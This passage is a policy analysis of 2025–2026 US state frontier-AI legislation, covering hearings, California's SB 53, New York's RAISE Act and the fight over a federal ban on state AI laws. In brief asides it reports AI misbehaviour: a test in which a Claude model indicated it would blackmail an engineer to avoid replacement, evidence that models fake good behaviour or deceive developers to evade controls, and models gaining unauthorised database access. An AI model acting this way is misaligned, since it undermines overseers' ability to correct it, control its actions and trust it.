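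The main disagreement is about what should count as evidence. People who give priority to present harms want legislators to act on injuries that have already happened. Cuéllar replied that, for some risks, it would be too late to act after an injury. Each side's position is reasonable for the harms it is concerned with, and a legislature can pass both kinds of law. The two kinds compete mainly for committee time and for legislators' willingness to oppose the industry.

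Despite their disagreement, both sides want outside evaluation, disclosure and whistleblower protection. *Testimony* recommends treating a system as high-risk if its developer can't easily control or explain it, which is close to Bengio's worry about frontier models. That test might be too broad to use, since it could cover almost any chatbot.

### Who was invited

The chair largely decides whom to invite to an informational hearing. Neither of Bauer-Kahan's panels included an AI company, and nobody spoke for open-model developers or for the computer scientists who had opposed SB 1047. The only member of the public to comment was Ivan Fernandez of the California Federation of Labor Unions. He cited the second panel's evidence that models can fake good behaviour as a reason to regulate automated decisions at work, the first panel's subject.

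Gonzalez invited more opponents, and her report says the industry panel was the longest of the six. But she also chose the order of the panels. Union representatives spoke first because the committee considers workers essential partners. After two panels of industry groups and companies that use AI, she introduced the academics and auditors as a rebuttal, and advocates and community groups followed. Thirteen of the 20 witnesses supported the bill, and all ten legislators who attended were Democrats. No panel represented people who work on catastrophic risk.

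As far as the records show, no frontier developer testified in its own name at any of the three hearings. The committees therefore didn't hear from the witnesses who have the most to gain from weak rules but also know the most about the models. California's members couldn't ask a company what its tests cost or which results it keeps private, which are the facts a transparency law is supposed to reveal.

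### Did the testimony change anything?

It is hard to tell whether the California hearing led to any amendments. SB 53 later included several of the second panel's recommendations, but Cuéllar's group had already published most of them in its draft report. Bauer-Kahan said members of the group had also briefed her in person. If the experts influenced her, they probably did so before they testified. Michigan's committee did not amend its bill.

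Testimony is more likely to have had a detectable effect in New York, because the hearing's stated purpose was partly to adjust the bill and many witnesses asked for specific changes. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America wanted the opt-out notice to include information from the reports that companies must file. Maren Hurley-Matz of the New Economy Project wanted a shorter wait for appeals than the bill's 45 to 90 days. Julia Stoyanovich of New York University wanted the bill to say "people" instead of "users", because many of those affected never chose to use the system. Gonzalez's report lists these requests but contains no promise to adopt any of them. If a later version of the bill includes one of these changes, the hearing would be a plausible source, though a witness may have made the same request privately.

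Much of what happened fits the common sceptical view that members make up their minds before a hearing and use it to collect support. Bauer-Kahan argued for regulation before any witness had spoken, and many of her questions invited witnesses to answer her opponents. Gonzalez organised a rebuttal to the critics of her own bill. Macedo started with a concern about costs and ended with the same concern after hearing the experts' replies.

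Still, a member who has decided whether to regulate may be unsure how. Bauer-Kahan seemed unsure what to do about open models, and she interrupted Esvelt to check that he was talking about chatbots anyone could use. The year before, Joe Patterson and Jacqui Irwin had both seemed open to persuasion on SB 1047. The sceptical view probably describes chairs and sponsors better than the rest of a committee. But in California, most of the other members didn't speak, and only two besides the chair asked a question.

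## 2025: how California and New York passed frontier AI laws

Scott Wiener introduced SB 53, his successor to SB 1047, on 7 January 2025, just over three months after Newsom's veto. By its first hearing in March, it contained only the old bill's whistleblower protections and its plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster. Wiener added safety duties in July, after the governor's working group published its advice, and legislators weakened many of them by early September to answer industry objections. New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on terms that brought it close to California's law.

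### What SB 53 requires

The law has two levels of duty, according to *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the final text. Any developer that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations must publish a short transparency report when it releases the model, with basic facts such as the model's intended uses. The developer must also report critical safety incidents and must not retaliate against certain employees who report dangers.

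Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. The law sets no standard for any of these. For example, a company must describe its approach to outside evaluation, but it doesn't have to hire an evaluator. It can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

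The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. For the smallest company in this group, that is about 0.2% of annual revenue. Damage to a company's reputation may therefore deter it more than the fine.

Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. A company may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, and a transparency report would only appear at release.

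The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it kills or injures someone. Harm on the scale of a catastrophic risk also counts, even if it is only property damage of more than $1 billion. The only category that requires no actual harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Developers have 15 days to report an incident. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

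*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) reviews SB 53 a year after it passed. It notes that models have since exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. A developer might not have to report such an event under SB 53 if nobody was hurt. The report urges California to make sure it receives enough information on serious incidents. Co-author Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar helped lead the governor's working group and now works at Anthropic.

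### The version that passed 37 to 0

The version of SB 53 that the Senate passed in May 2025 did not require companies to publish frameworks or report incidents. Its whistleblower protections covered companies that had trained a model using at least $100 million worth of computing power, according to a March committee analysis reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). That committee had received no opposition to the bill. In April, the Senate Judiciary Committee recommended it for the consent calendar, a list of bills that legislators expect to pass without argument.

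On 28 May, all ten Republican senators and 27 Democrats voted for the bill, and three Democrats did not vote. The Republicans were willing to give legal protection to AI company employees who report a catastrophic danger, even though Wiener's office had told a committee that the Trump administration was "shredding the guardrails" on AI. But the bill required little else of companies and no organisation was lobbying against it, so senators had little reason to vote no. The vote therefore doesn't show whether they would have supported requiring companies to publish safety frameworks, or fining companies that broke them.

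When the bill returned to the Senate in September with those duties added, it passed 29 to 8. The May vote had been 37–0, with three senators not voting, so at least five of the eight opponents had supported the earlier version. They may have disliked the new duties or responded to the lobbying that followed. The committee's September analysis still lists the 37–0 vote on its first page, although that vote was on a very different version of the bill.

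### The concessions

The working group published its final report on 17 June, and Wiener amended SB 53 on 8 July. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that he may have taken the report as approval to go ahead. The July version required detailed safety protocols, independent audits from 2030 and fines of up to $10 million. It also let the attorney general update the definition of a covered developer.

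The Assembly's privacy committee approved this version 10 to 0 on 16 July. Before the committee considered the bill again on 11 September, legislators narrowed it in 13 ways "to address opposition concerns". Most of the changes answered complaints about vagueness, secrecy, penalties or the burden on smaller companies.

The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, argued that "catastrophic risk" was too vague and that companies could be investigated for what a model might do. Legislators tightened the definition and excluded harm caused by information already public in much the same form. They also required companies to report some types of incident only if they caused actual harm. These changes gave companies more certainty, but the state will receive fewer reports of near misses.

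The Chamber of Progress also said that the paperwork would take money and time from start-ups. The final bill requires full safety frameworks only from companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which exempted more companies from the main duties. The committee describes this threshold as an increase from $100 million, but an Assembly floor analysis of the 2 September version describes the revenue test as new.

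Other trade groups objected to the revenue test because it left out small companies. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet wrote that a small developer could build a dangerous model, and gave China's DeepSeek as an example. They quoted the working group's warning that tests based on a developer's size were "generally undesirable". Their argument was sound, though it also suited large members that didn't want smaller competitors to escape the rules.

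**Trade secrets.** Companies no longer had to publish risk assessments of models they used internally, and sent confidential summaries to the state instead. The three trade groups had welcomed the reduced detail, but still thought that quarterly summaries were unnecessary and that hackers or foreign governments might get hold of them.

Legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and excused false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. The trade groups replied that even $1 million was too much for "a possible paperwork error". They also wanted 60 days to correct violations before facing a penalty and more flexibility on the 15-day deadline, but got neither.

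The same groups thought that existing law already protected whistleblowers and that one industry shouldn't have special rules. Legislators kept the new protections but removed contractors from them. The committee pointed out that this excludes the outside auditors and red-teamers whom companies hire to look for dangerous behaviour in their models. The protections also cover only employees whose work deals with the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees can still use California's general whistleblower law if they report a violation of law, but it may not protect them if they report a danger that breaks no law.

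Dropping the audits was probably the biggest loss for the bill's supporters. The committee noted that the audits had matched the working group's emphasis on independent evaluation, but it didn't identify a specific objection that removing them addressed. In May, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, had mentioned complaints about a shortage of AI auditors, but she was discussing automated decisions.

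Legislators also took away the attorney general's power to update the definitions. California's Department of Technology will instead recommend changes each year, which will take effect only if the Legislature passes them. Incident reports now go to the Office of Emergency Services instead of the attorney general. Cost may have been one reason, since the state's Department of Justice had estimated that running the earlier version would take eight staff and about $2 million a year, which it could not cover.

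The bill's backers quoted the working group's report to justify nearly every duty in the bill, and the trade groups quoted it to argue against the revenue test. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* points out that Fei-Fei Li, one of the group's leaders, runs an AI start-up backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. That connection is a fair reason to ask about the group's independence, but the group recommended more outside evaluation than the Legislature passed.

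### Supporters and opponents

Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project backed SB 53. The first two had also backed SB 1047. Unions, children's groups, AI safety organisations and the University of California also supported SB 53.

Anthropic was the only frontier developer on the list of supporters. It wrote to the committee that SB 53 avoided the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047 and would formalise what Anthropic and several competitors already did. Like SB 1047's supporters, it argued that without a law, competition could push companies to cut back their safety programmes. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, since a law based on its existing practices would require little change from it and would stop competitors from doing less. Its argument may still be right, but its support for SB 53 is weak evidence that it would accept stricter rules.

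No frontier developer registered opposition to the bill in its own name. The Chamber of Progress, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, the Business Software Alliance and the Consumer Technology Association opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association registered as "oppose unless amended", meaning they would drop their opposition if specific changes were made. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to reconsider their positions, because the final amendments had come out only the week before.

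### How California legislators voted

The dates and totals below come from LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The party figures are counts by party of the names in CalMatters' record and in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025).

| Date in 2025 | Vote | Yes–no | Party split, where available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Senate Governmental Organization | 13–0 | 10 Democrats and 3 Republicans yes; 1 of each not voting |
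| 8 April | Senate Judiciary | 13–0 | 11 Democrats and 2 Republicans yes |
| 23 May | Senate Appropriations | 6–0 | 5 Democrats and 1 Republican yes; 1 Republican not voting |
| 28 May | Senate floor | 37–0 | 27 Democrats and 10 Republicans yes; 3 Democrats not voting |
| 1 July | Assembly Judiciary | 12–0 | 9 Democrats and 3 Republicans yes |
| 16 July | Assembly Privacy | 10–0 | 9 Democrats and 1 Republican yes; 2 Democrats and 3 Republicans not voting |
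| 29 August | Assembly Appropriations | 11–1 | 11 Democrats yes; 1 Republican no, 3 not voting |
| 11 September | Assembly Privacy, second vote | 12–1 | |
| 12 September | Assembly floor | 59–7 | |
| 13 September | Senate, on the Assembly's amendments | 29–8 | |

Republican support fell after the July amendments. On 1 July, a week before the amendments, every Republican who voted in the Assembly Judiciary Committee supported the bill. One of them, Alexandra Macedo, had questioned the cost of regulation at the May hearing and did not vote on the new version in the privacy committee two weeks later. A missing vote can mean only that a member was absent, and Isaac Bryan, a Democrat, also voted yes in the first committee and did not vote in the second. The August vote is clearer evidence, because none of the four Republicans on the Appropriations Committee supported the bill, including Diane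 Dixon and Kate Sanchez, who had voted for it on 1 July.

SB 53 did better on the Assembly floor than SB 1047, which had passed 48 to 16. Its final Senate vote was almost the same as SB 1047's 30 to 9, although SB 53 was a much weaker bill. Democrats held 30 of the 40 Senate seats, so both results are consistent with a mostly party-line vote. The concessions may have won over some doubtful Assembly members, but they seem to have gained few votes in the Senate.

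Wiener probably needed the concessions more for the governor than for the Legislature, which had already passed a stricter bill in 2024. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. His office's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), called the law's requirements "commonsense guardrails" that would build public trust without holding back innovation.

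### The RAISE Act as New York's legislature passed it

Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, sponsored the RAISE Act. Their version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations by developers that had spent over $100 million on training compute. It aimed to prevent "critical harm", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage.

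The bill required developers to keep a safety and security protocol and report serious incidents within 72 hours. It also banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, a substantial cost for a company spending $100 million on training.

The legislature passed the bill in June 2025 with support from both parties, according to *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). The paper is from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wanted stronger rules than California's.

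### Bores defends the bill

Bores, who later ran for Congress, answered questions on the Assembly floor for about 90 minutes. Most of the members who pressed him were Republicans.

Jake Blumencranz, a Republican, asked whether the threshold of 100 people meant that the bill would not cover a frontier model bringing down a plane with 87 passengers. Bores replied that ordinary liability law already covers harm after it happens, whereas his bill identified the extreme cases that developers had to plan for in advance. Blumencranz said the number was still "a little arbitrary", and Bores agreed that any number was a choice. The signed law uses a threshold of 50, so a crash with 87 victims would now be large enough if the model's part in it met the rest of the definition.

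Brian Maher, another Republican, asked whether a company could face penalties for sorting names in a spreadsheet, since surnames can indicate ethnicity. Bores said that a spreadsheet wasn't AI under the bill, let alone a frontier model, and that the bill had "no bias or discrimination clauses". He called discrimination a real problem that belonged in other legislation. His answer kept the debate away from a subject that already divided the parties. Jacobson and colleagues, who studied earlier state AI bills, would expect that to help win over Republicans, though Bores was answering a question and may not have intended it as a strategy.

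Several members preferred to leave the matter to the federal government. Mary Beth Walsh, a Republican, asked whether a federal law would be better, and Bores agreed that it would. When her colleague Daniel Norber suggested relying on existing federal agencies, Bores said that was a question for whichever party controlled them. A stronger answer to this serious objection would have been that no federal law required frontier developers to publish or follow safety plans.

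Lester Chang, also a Republican, doubted that AI was that dangerous. He expected companies to use it for marketing, fashion and animation, and thought the main threats were scams and stolen secrets. "But I don't see deaths," he said. Bores pointed to biological terrorism. In answer to Michael Novakhov, another Republican, he also mentioned models that had resisted being shut down, including by blackmailing a developer.

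The blackmail happened in a test in which, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, researchers at Anthropic told a Claude model that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model then indicated that it would blackmail the engineer. The test doesn't show whether such behaviour would kill anyone, which Chang doubted.

Bores repeatedly cited a memo against the bill in which Will Rinehart of the think tank AEI estimated that a company would need one full-time employee to comply. An opponent's low estimate is useful to a sponsor because opponents usually have a reason to exaggerate costs. But Rinehart didn't speak for a company that would have to do the work. One employee also seems too few to test models, write the protocol and investigate incidents within 72 hours, unless the company already does most of this.

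Most members had probably decided how to vote before the debate, but it put Bores's reading of the bill on the record and shows what he had to explain. Several objections were about what the bill covered, and he could answer those from the text. He could say less about how likely a catastrophe was.

### What Hochul changed

In New York, a governor who wants changes to a bill can sign it after legislative leaders agree to pass a second bill, called a chapter amendment, that makes those changes. Hochul signed the RAISE Act this way on 19 December 2025. The amending bill was A 9449 in the Assembly and S 8828 in the Senate. She signed S 8828 on 27 March 2026, according to Intelligibberish's *AI Regulation Tracker* (2026).

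The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* describes Hochul's amendments to the RAISE Act. The most important one removed the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. Hochul also replaced the training-cost test with California's $500 million revenue test, adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk and cut the maximum fines by 90%. The amendments added the transparency report that SB 53 requires and made the safety framework more detailed.

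The $500 million threshold and the $1 million fine were concessions to SB 53's opponents in the last weeks of California's session, and three months later Hochul used both as a model for New York's law. Companies had complained about facing different rules in the two states, and matching California's text mostly resolved that complaint. It also meant that New York gave up the part of its bill that could have stopped a dangerous release.

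ARI had praised that part a month before Hochul signed. It argued that a law should require reasonable safeguards and forbid releases that pose an unreasonable catastrophic risk, so that the public would have some recourse against a company that failed to protect it. AEI supports the approach both states adopted, partly because transparency laws hold developers to their safety commitments. Both arguments have merit, but holding companies to their commitments doesn't address ARI's concern about companies that commit to very little.

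Hochul weakened the bill but also added new requirements. Large developers must now file a statement with New York's Department of Financial Services, which also regulates banks and insurers, before they operate a frontier model in the state. The statement names the company's owners and contacts, and the company must update it at least every two years. Developers pay fees to cover the programme's cost, and the department can fine them up to $1,000 a day for not complying.

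### The two laws compared

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | The same, if developed or operated at least partly in New York; exempts universities doing research |
| Who has the most duties | Developers with revenue above $500 million | The same |
| Safety framework and transparency reports | Required | Required |
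| Normal deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after forming a reasonable belief that an incident occurred |
| Deadline if there is imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Agency that receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | None in the Act |
| Statement of ownership | No | Yes |
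| Changes without a new law | The Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions | The Department of Financial Services can make rules |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

*With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) calls the remaining differences "minor but meaningful". A company that operates in both states can use largely the same framework and reports, but it must meet New York's shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Companies may end up following that deadline in California too, since a company that has already written a report for New York has little reason to wait another 12 days before sending it to California.

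The RAISE Act covers only models developed or operated in New York, which could help it in court. Under a doctrine called the Dormant Commerce Clause, judges can strike down a state law that interferes too much with business between states. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks New York's law may be more likely to survive such a challenge than California's, which has no such limit. The limit would exempt few leading models, because companies offer them to customers nationwide.

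New York's power to make rules may turn out to be the largest difference between the two laws. Hochul signed a weaker law than the one legislators had passed, but it lets the Department of Financial Services consider additional reporting and publication requirements without going back to the legislature. California's legislators would have to pass another bill to add such requirements. ARI had criticised SB 53 for lacking a good way to keep up with the technology, a criticism that applies less to New York's law.

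## 2025: state legislators of both parties oppose a federal ban on state AI laws

In May 2025, Republicans in the US House of Representatives put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into President Trump's budget bill. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act were still pending, and the ban could have made both unenforceable if they passed. State legislators from both parties campaigned against it, and the Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Supporters tried to revive the ban that autumn through a defence bill, and in December Trump turned to an executive order.

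### The ban in the House bill

The proposed federal ban would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems". Tabin (2025) told a Vermont committee in *Testimony on Behalf of the National Conference of State Legislatures* that states could still have kept laws that made AI easier to deploy, general laws that treated AI like any other technology, and laws with criminal penalties. A state could have prosecuted someone for making AI-generated images of child abuse, but it could not have enforced most civil rules written specifically for AI.

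The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the ban by 29 votes to 24, according to IAPP's *Proposed federal moratorium on US state-level AI regulation passes House committee*. The full House passed the budget bill containing the ban later that month. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, admitted that she had voted for the bill without knowing about the ban and would have voted no had she known, according to StateScoop's *State lawmakers push back on federal proposal to limit AI regulation*. Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, said several other House members had told his team the same thing, according to Deseret News (2025).

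### The Senate's version

Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a bill by a simple majority, but the Senate's Byrd Rule bars provisions that have only an incidental effect on the budget. Senate Republicans therefore rewrote the ban as a funding condition. States would have to pause enforcement of their AI laws to get a share of $500 million in grants for AI infrastructure. Opponents, including the officers of the National Conference of State Legislatures (2025), saw this as a threat to the states' federal broadband funding. The Senate's rules adviser let the new version stay in the bill, according to KSL's *Some Utah GOP lawmakers push back against federal pause on AI laws*.

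Some Republican senators objected that their own states had valuable AI laws and that the ban put popular internet grants at risk (Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium*, 2025). Ted Cruz of Texas, who led the push for the ban in the Senate, negotiated a compromise with one of the critics, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. It would have shortened the ban to five years and exempted some state laws (Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*). But critics said states still couldn't have enforced rules that put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems (PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). Blackburn withdrew her support, saying the provision "could allow Big Tech to continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives" (MeriTalk's *Senate overwhelmingly strikes AI regulation moratorium from bill*).

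Blackburn and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, then proposed deleting the ban altogether. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who opposed the whole budget bill, voted to keep it. The vote overstates opposition to preemption, because Cruz voted to delete his own provision after the deal collapsed. Republican leaders also wanted to pass the budget before 4 July and had little reason to keep fighting over AI.

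### What state legislators did

The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which represents state legislatures in Washington, wrote to the House committee on 14 May to oppose the ban (*NCSL Opposes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Legislation*, 2025). It relied on a resolution that its members had passed unanimously the previous August, about nine months before the committee took up the ban. The resolution asked Congress to set a minimum standard for AI and let states exceed it.

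Thirty-five Members of the California Legislature (2025) sent a letter to House leaders on 20 May. They included Scott Wiener, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan and three Republicans: Juan Alanis, Carl DeMaio and Joe Patterson.

The largest letter went to Congress on 3 June with 260 signatures from all 50 states. The signatories were 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent, according to MacKenzie's *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption*. Brandon Guffey, a Republican in South Carolina's House, and Liz Larson, a Democrat in South Dakota's Senate, led the letter. ARI and four other advocacy groups organised it, according to *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*. The signatories volunteered and made up only about 3.5% of the country's state legislators, so the letter can't show how common their view was. Still, opponents of the ban found as many Republicans as Democrats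 willing to sign, even though the ban was part of a Republican president's main bill.

Utah provides better evidence of how widespread the opposition was, though only for one state. Doug Fiefia, a first-term Republican who used to work at Google, wrote a letter dated 6 June to the state's US senators. At least 62 of Utah's 104 legislators signed it, including Mike Schultz, the Republican Speaker of the state House. In an interview for KSL NewsRadio's *Utah lawmakers challenge AI moratorium in Trump's 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* (2025), Fiefia said that Utah's members of Congress had told him the number of names gave them leverage. This is only his account, but state legislators could plausibly have influenced the Senate this way.

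Eight Republican legislators from six states repeated the message on a press call that ARI hosted on 26 June. Guffey said that if the ban passed, he would get South Carolina to regulate AI just to challenge the ban in court, according to Pluribus News' *GOP state lawmakers blast federal AI regulation moratorium*. Seventeen Republican governors also wrote to congressional leaders (Ivey, Dunleavy and colleagues, 2025).

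### Their reasons

Many legislators objected to the ban as an intrusion on the states, whatever they thought of AI. "I believe in states' rights," the Minnesota senator Eric Lucero told The Minnesota Star Tribune (*Federal proposal to bar state AI regulations hits bipartisan resistance in Minnesota*, 2025). Fiefia called states "laboratories for innovation" in policy. He accepted that the country was competing with China, but said that moving fast "doesn't mean we can't do so with a seat belt".

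The California legislators added a constitutional argument. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress can't order state legislatures not to pass a law. Congress can override state laws by regulating private companies, but the Californians argued that the ban did not do this because it contained no federal rules for AI. Their argument was weaker than they suggested, because the Court accepted in the same decision that Congress can give companies a right to operate free of certain state rules, as it did for airlines. A judge might have read the AI ban that way. The Senate version partly avoided the problem, since a state could keep its laws by turning down the money.

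Child protection was the most emotive argument against the ban. Guffey warned that children would die if states couldn't regulate AI, and cited a Florida teenager who killed himself after long conversations with an AI companion. The Californians described fake nude images of 16 pupils at one middle school and a Meta chatbot that held sexual conversations with users who said they were children.

Other arguments were about consumers. The national letter mentioned scams against older people and new threats to workers and artists. Utah legislators wanted to keep rules that make companies disclose their use of AI in fields like finance and mental health. Fiefia also thought a ban would hurt responsible businesses by letting their competitors behave unethically.

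Legislators who opposed the ban hardly mentioned catastrophic risk. The California letter doesn't mention it, although Wiener had written SB 1047 and Bauer-Kahan held a hearing on the subject a week later. Legislators trying to persuade a Republican House had good reason to start with children and states' rights, which already had Republican support. The ban also threatened every kind of AI law, so its opponents didn't have to agree about frontier models.

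### Why opposing the ban didn't mean supporting safety bills

Patterson and Jacqui Irwin, a Democrat who also signed the California letter, had both voted against SB 1047 in August 2024. They wanted California to be able to regulate AI, but that didn't commit them to any particular regulation.

Kirk Cullimore, the Republican senator behind most of Utah's AI laws, signed Fiefia's letter but was more open to federal limits. He told Deseret News that he would accept federal conditions on "foundational regulation", meaning state rules that restrict what kind of technology companies can develop. He objected to the ban because it was broad enough to cover Utah's laws, which don't impose such restrictions. Depending on its wording, a narrower ban along these lines could have spared Utah's disclosure rules but overridden the frontier AI laws of California and New York.

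Many opponents of the ban also wanted a federal standard eventually, but they objected to losing state laws before Congress had replaced them. The California legislators conceded that a "patchwork" of state rules was undesirable. Cox agreed that a "hodgepodge" could make the country fall behind. Colorado's Democratic attorney general told Congress that the best framework would override state law in most areas and let state attorneys general enforce the federal rules (Weiser, in *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress RE*).

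### The case for one national rule

State legislators rarely argued for the ban in public, and Cullimore came about as close as any. Others wanted states to limit their own regulation of AI. Daniel Zolnikov, who sponsored Montana's right-to-compute law, and Keith Ammon, a New Hampshire Republican, wanted to make access to computing a fundamental right. Ammon compared it to freedom of the press, according to Pluribus News' *Right to compute bills push back on AI regulation*. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) recommends a "light-touch" approach that relies on existing laws (Power 107's *ALEC urges states to adopt 'light-touch' AI regulation*). It has more than 2,000 state legislators as members, according to its *2026 State AI Policy Toolkit* (2026). Not all of them necessarily agree with its advice, and those who do may still want states, not Congress, to decide.

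The fullest arguments for preemption came at a congressional hearing on 18 September 2025, recorded in the House Judiciary Committee's *AI at a Crossroads* (2026). Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, distinguished between using AI and developing it. If a state regulates how its schools or hospitals use AI, he argued, the effects stay mostly within its borders. But a company trains one frontier model for the whole country, and training a second to satisfy one state could cost a billion dollars. A California rule on training would therefore bind people in Texas, who can't vote in California.

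This is a good argument against state rules on how to train a model or whether to release it. It is weaker against SB 53, which Newsom signed 11 days after the hearing, because a developer can publish a safety framework for California without building a different model. Frazier himself called SB 53 the "least bad" state bill on AI development and praised its disclosures and whistleblower protections, though he wanted Congress to enact them instead.

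Frazier also thought the courts should limit such laws. In 2023, the Supreme Court upheld a California law that banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though most of the farms were in other states. He argued that the ruling didn't protect AI laws, since farmers can build separate pens for California but developers can't afford separate models. The distinction is reasonable, but the ruling still makes it harder to strike down a state law just because it forces companies elsewhere to change what they do.

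Frazier cited research on compliance costs, which found that a start-up with a budget of about $55,000 a month might pay outside lawyers $6,000 to change its privacy policy. Business leaders from Montana, Idaho and Washington had made a similar complaint that summer, arguing that state rules protected the largest companies from smaller rivals (westernmt.news' *Mountain West Leaders to Congress*). Laws like Colorado's AI Act do burden many ordinary businesses, but frontier laws mostly avoid this by placing their main duties on very large companies.

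Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, asked what a developer should do if one state required tests in 27 areas, another in 35 and a third in none. Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University who opposed broad preemption, admitted that this would be "very challenging". So far, the states have mostly avoided such conflicts by copying each other's laws. Governor Hochul complained about conflicting state rules the week before the hearing, and three months later she had New York's law rewritten to match California's.

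Some people who took catastrophic risk seriously concluded that it was too important to leave to the states. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wanted Congress to override state rules on frontier models before any others. He said state officials lacked the technical expertise and national security information to write such rules. Frazier thought AI had made biological weapons easier to build and considered them a federal responsibility. Kevin Kiley, a California Republican and former state legislator, said the country would get only "one shot" at managing very powerful AI.

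That conclusion depends on Congress acting. Zoe Lofgren, who had asked Newsom to veto SB 1047, still thought the bill had overreached on national security, but she opposed overriding state laws while Congress had "nothing put together". Darrell Issa, the Republican who chaired the hearing, agreed that preemption without a solution would be poorly received. Jamie Raskin, a Democrat, pointed out that Congress hadn't abolished state laws on child labour or pollution while it was deciding how to replace them.

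When Raskin asked whether Congress had ever overridden state laws without replacing them, Richards couldn't think of an example. Thierer had already mentioned a partial precedent, the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which temporarily barred states from taxing internet access. But that law covered a narrow group of taxes, while the AI ban would have covered laws on subjects as different as hiring software and chatbots.

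Some supporters of preemption present it as a way to give Congress time. In *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a letter to Congress, Americans for Prosperity and its allies asked for a limited period without certain state laws while Congress wrote a lasting framework. Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, had warned at the September hearing that some AI companies wanted preemption because they expected to stall Congress afterwards. A pause with a fixed end date would reduce that danger, but a ten-year pause would have given companies little reason to want a quick agreement.

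Members also disagreed about which states were regulating AI. The hearing's subtitle presented the choice as a national strategy or "Californication". On the same day, Winters and Weiland reported that 136 of the 219 state AI laws enacted by mid-August, or 62%, came from states that Trump had won in 2024. This undercuts the idea that AI regulation is a project of Democratic states. But the count gives a law against stalking someone with a robot the same weight as a law like SB 53, so it doesn't show whether California sets the rules for developers, as some worried.

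### The defence bill

The effort to block state AI laws continued after the July vote. In its AI Action Plan, published that month, the White House recommended withholding federal AI money from states with "burdensome" AI rules but said the federal government shouldn't interfere with "prudent" state laws, the Cato Institute reports. By 17 November, House Republican leaders were considering adding preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, from the Center for American Progress.

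State legislators sent another joint letter the following week. MacKenzie's *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA* gives a party breakdown that adds up to only 280. In June 2026, 203 legislators wrote to oppose a draft bill that would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Senator Mike Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* gives the party figures for that letter.

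| Joint letter | Republicans | Democrats | Independents | Republican share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025, on the budget bill | 130 | 129 | 1 | 50% |
| November 2025, on the defence bill | 103 | 176 | 1 | 37% |
| June 2026, on the three-year proposal | 98 | 104 | 1 | 48% |

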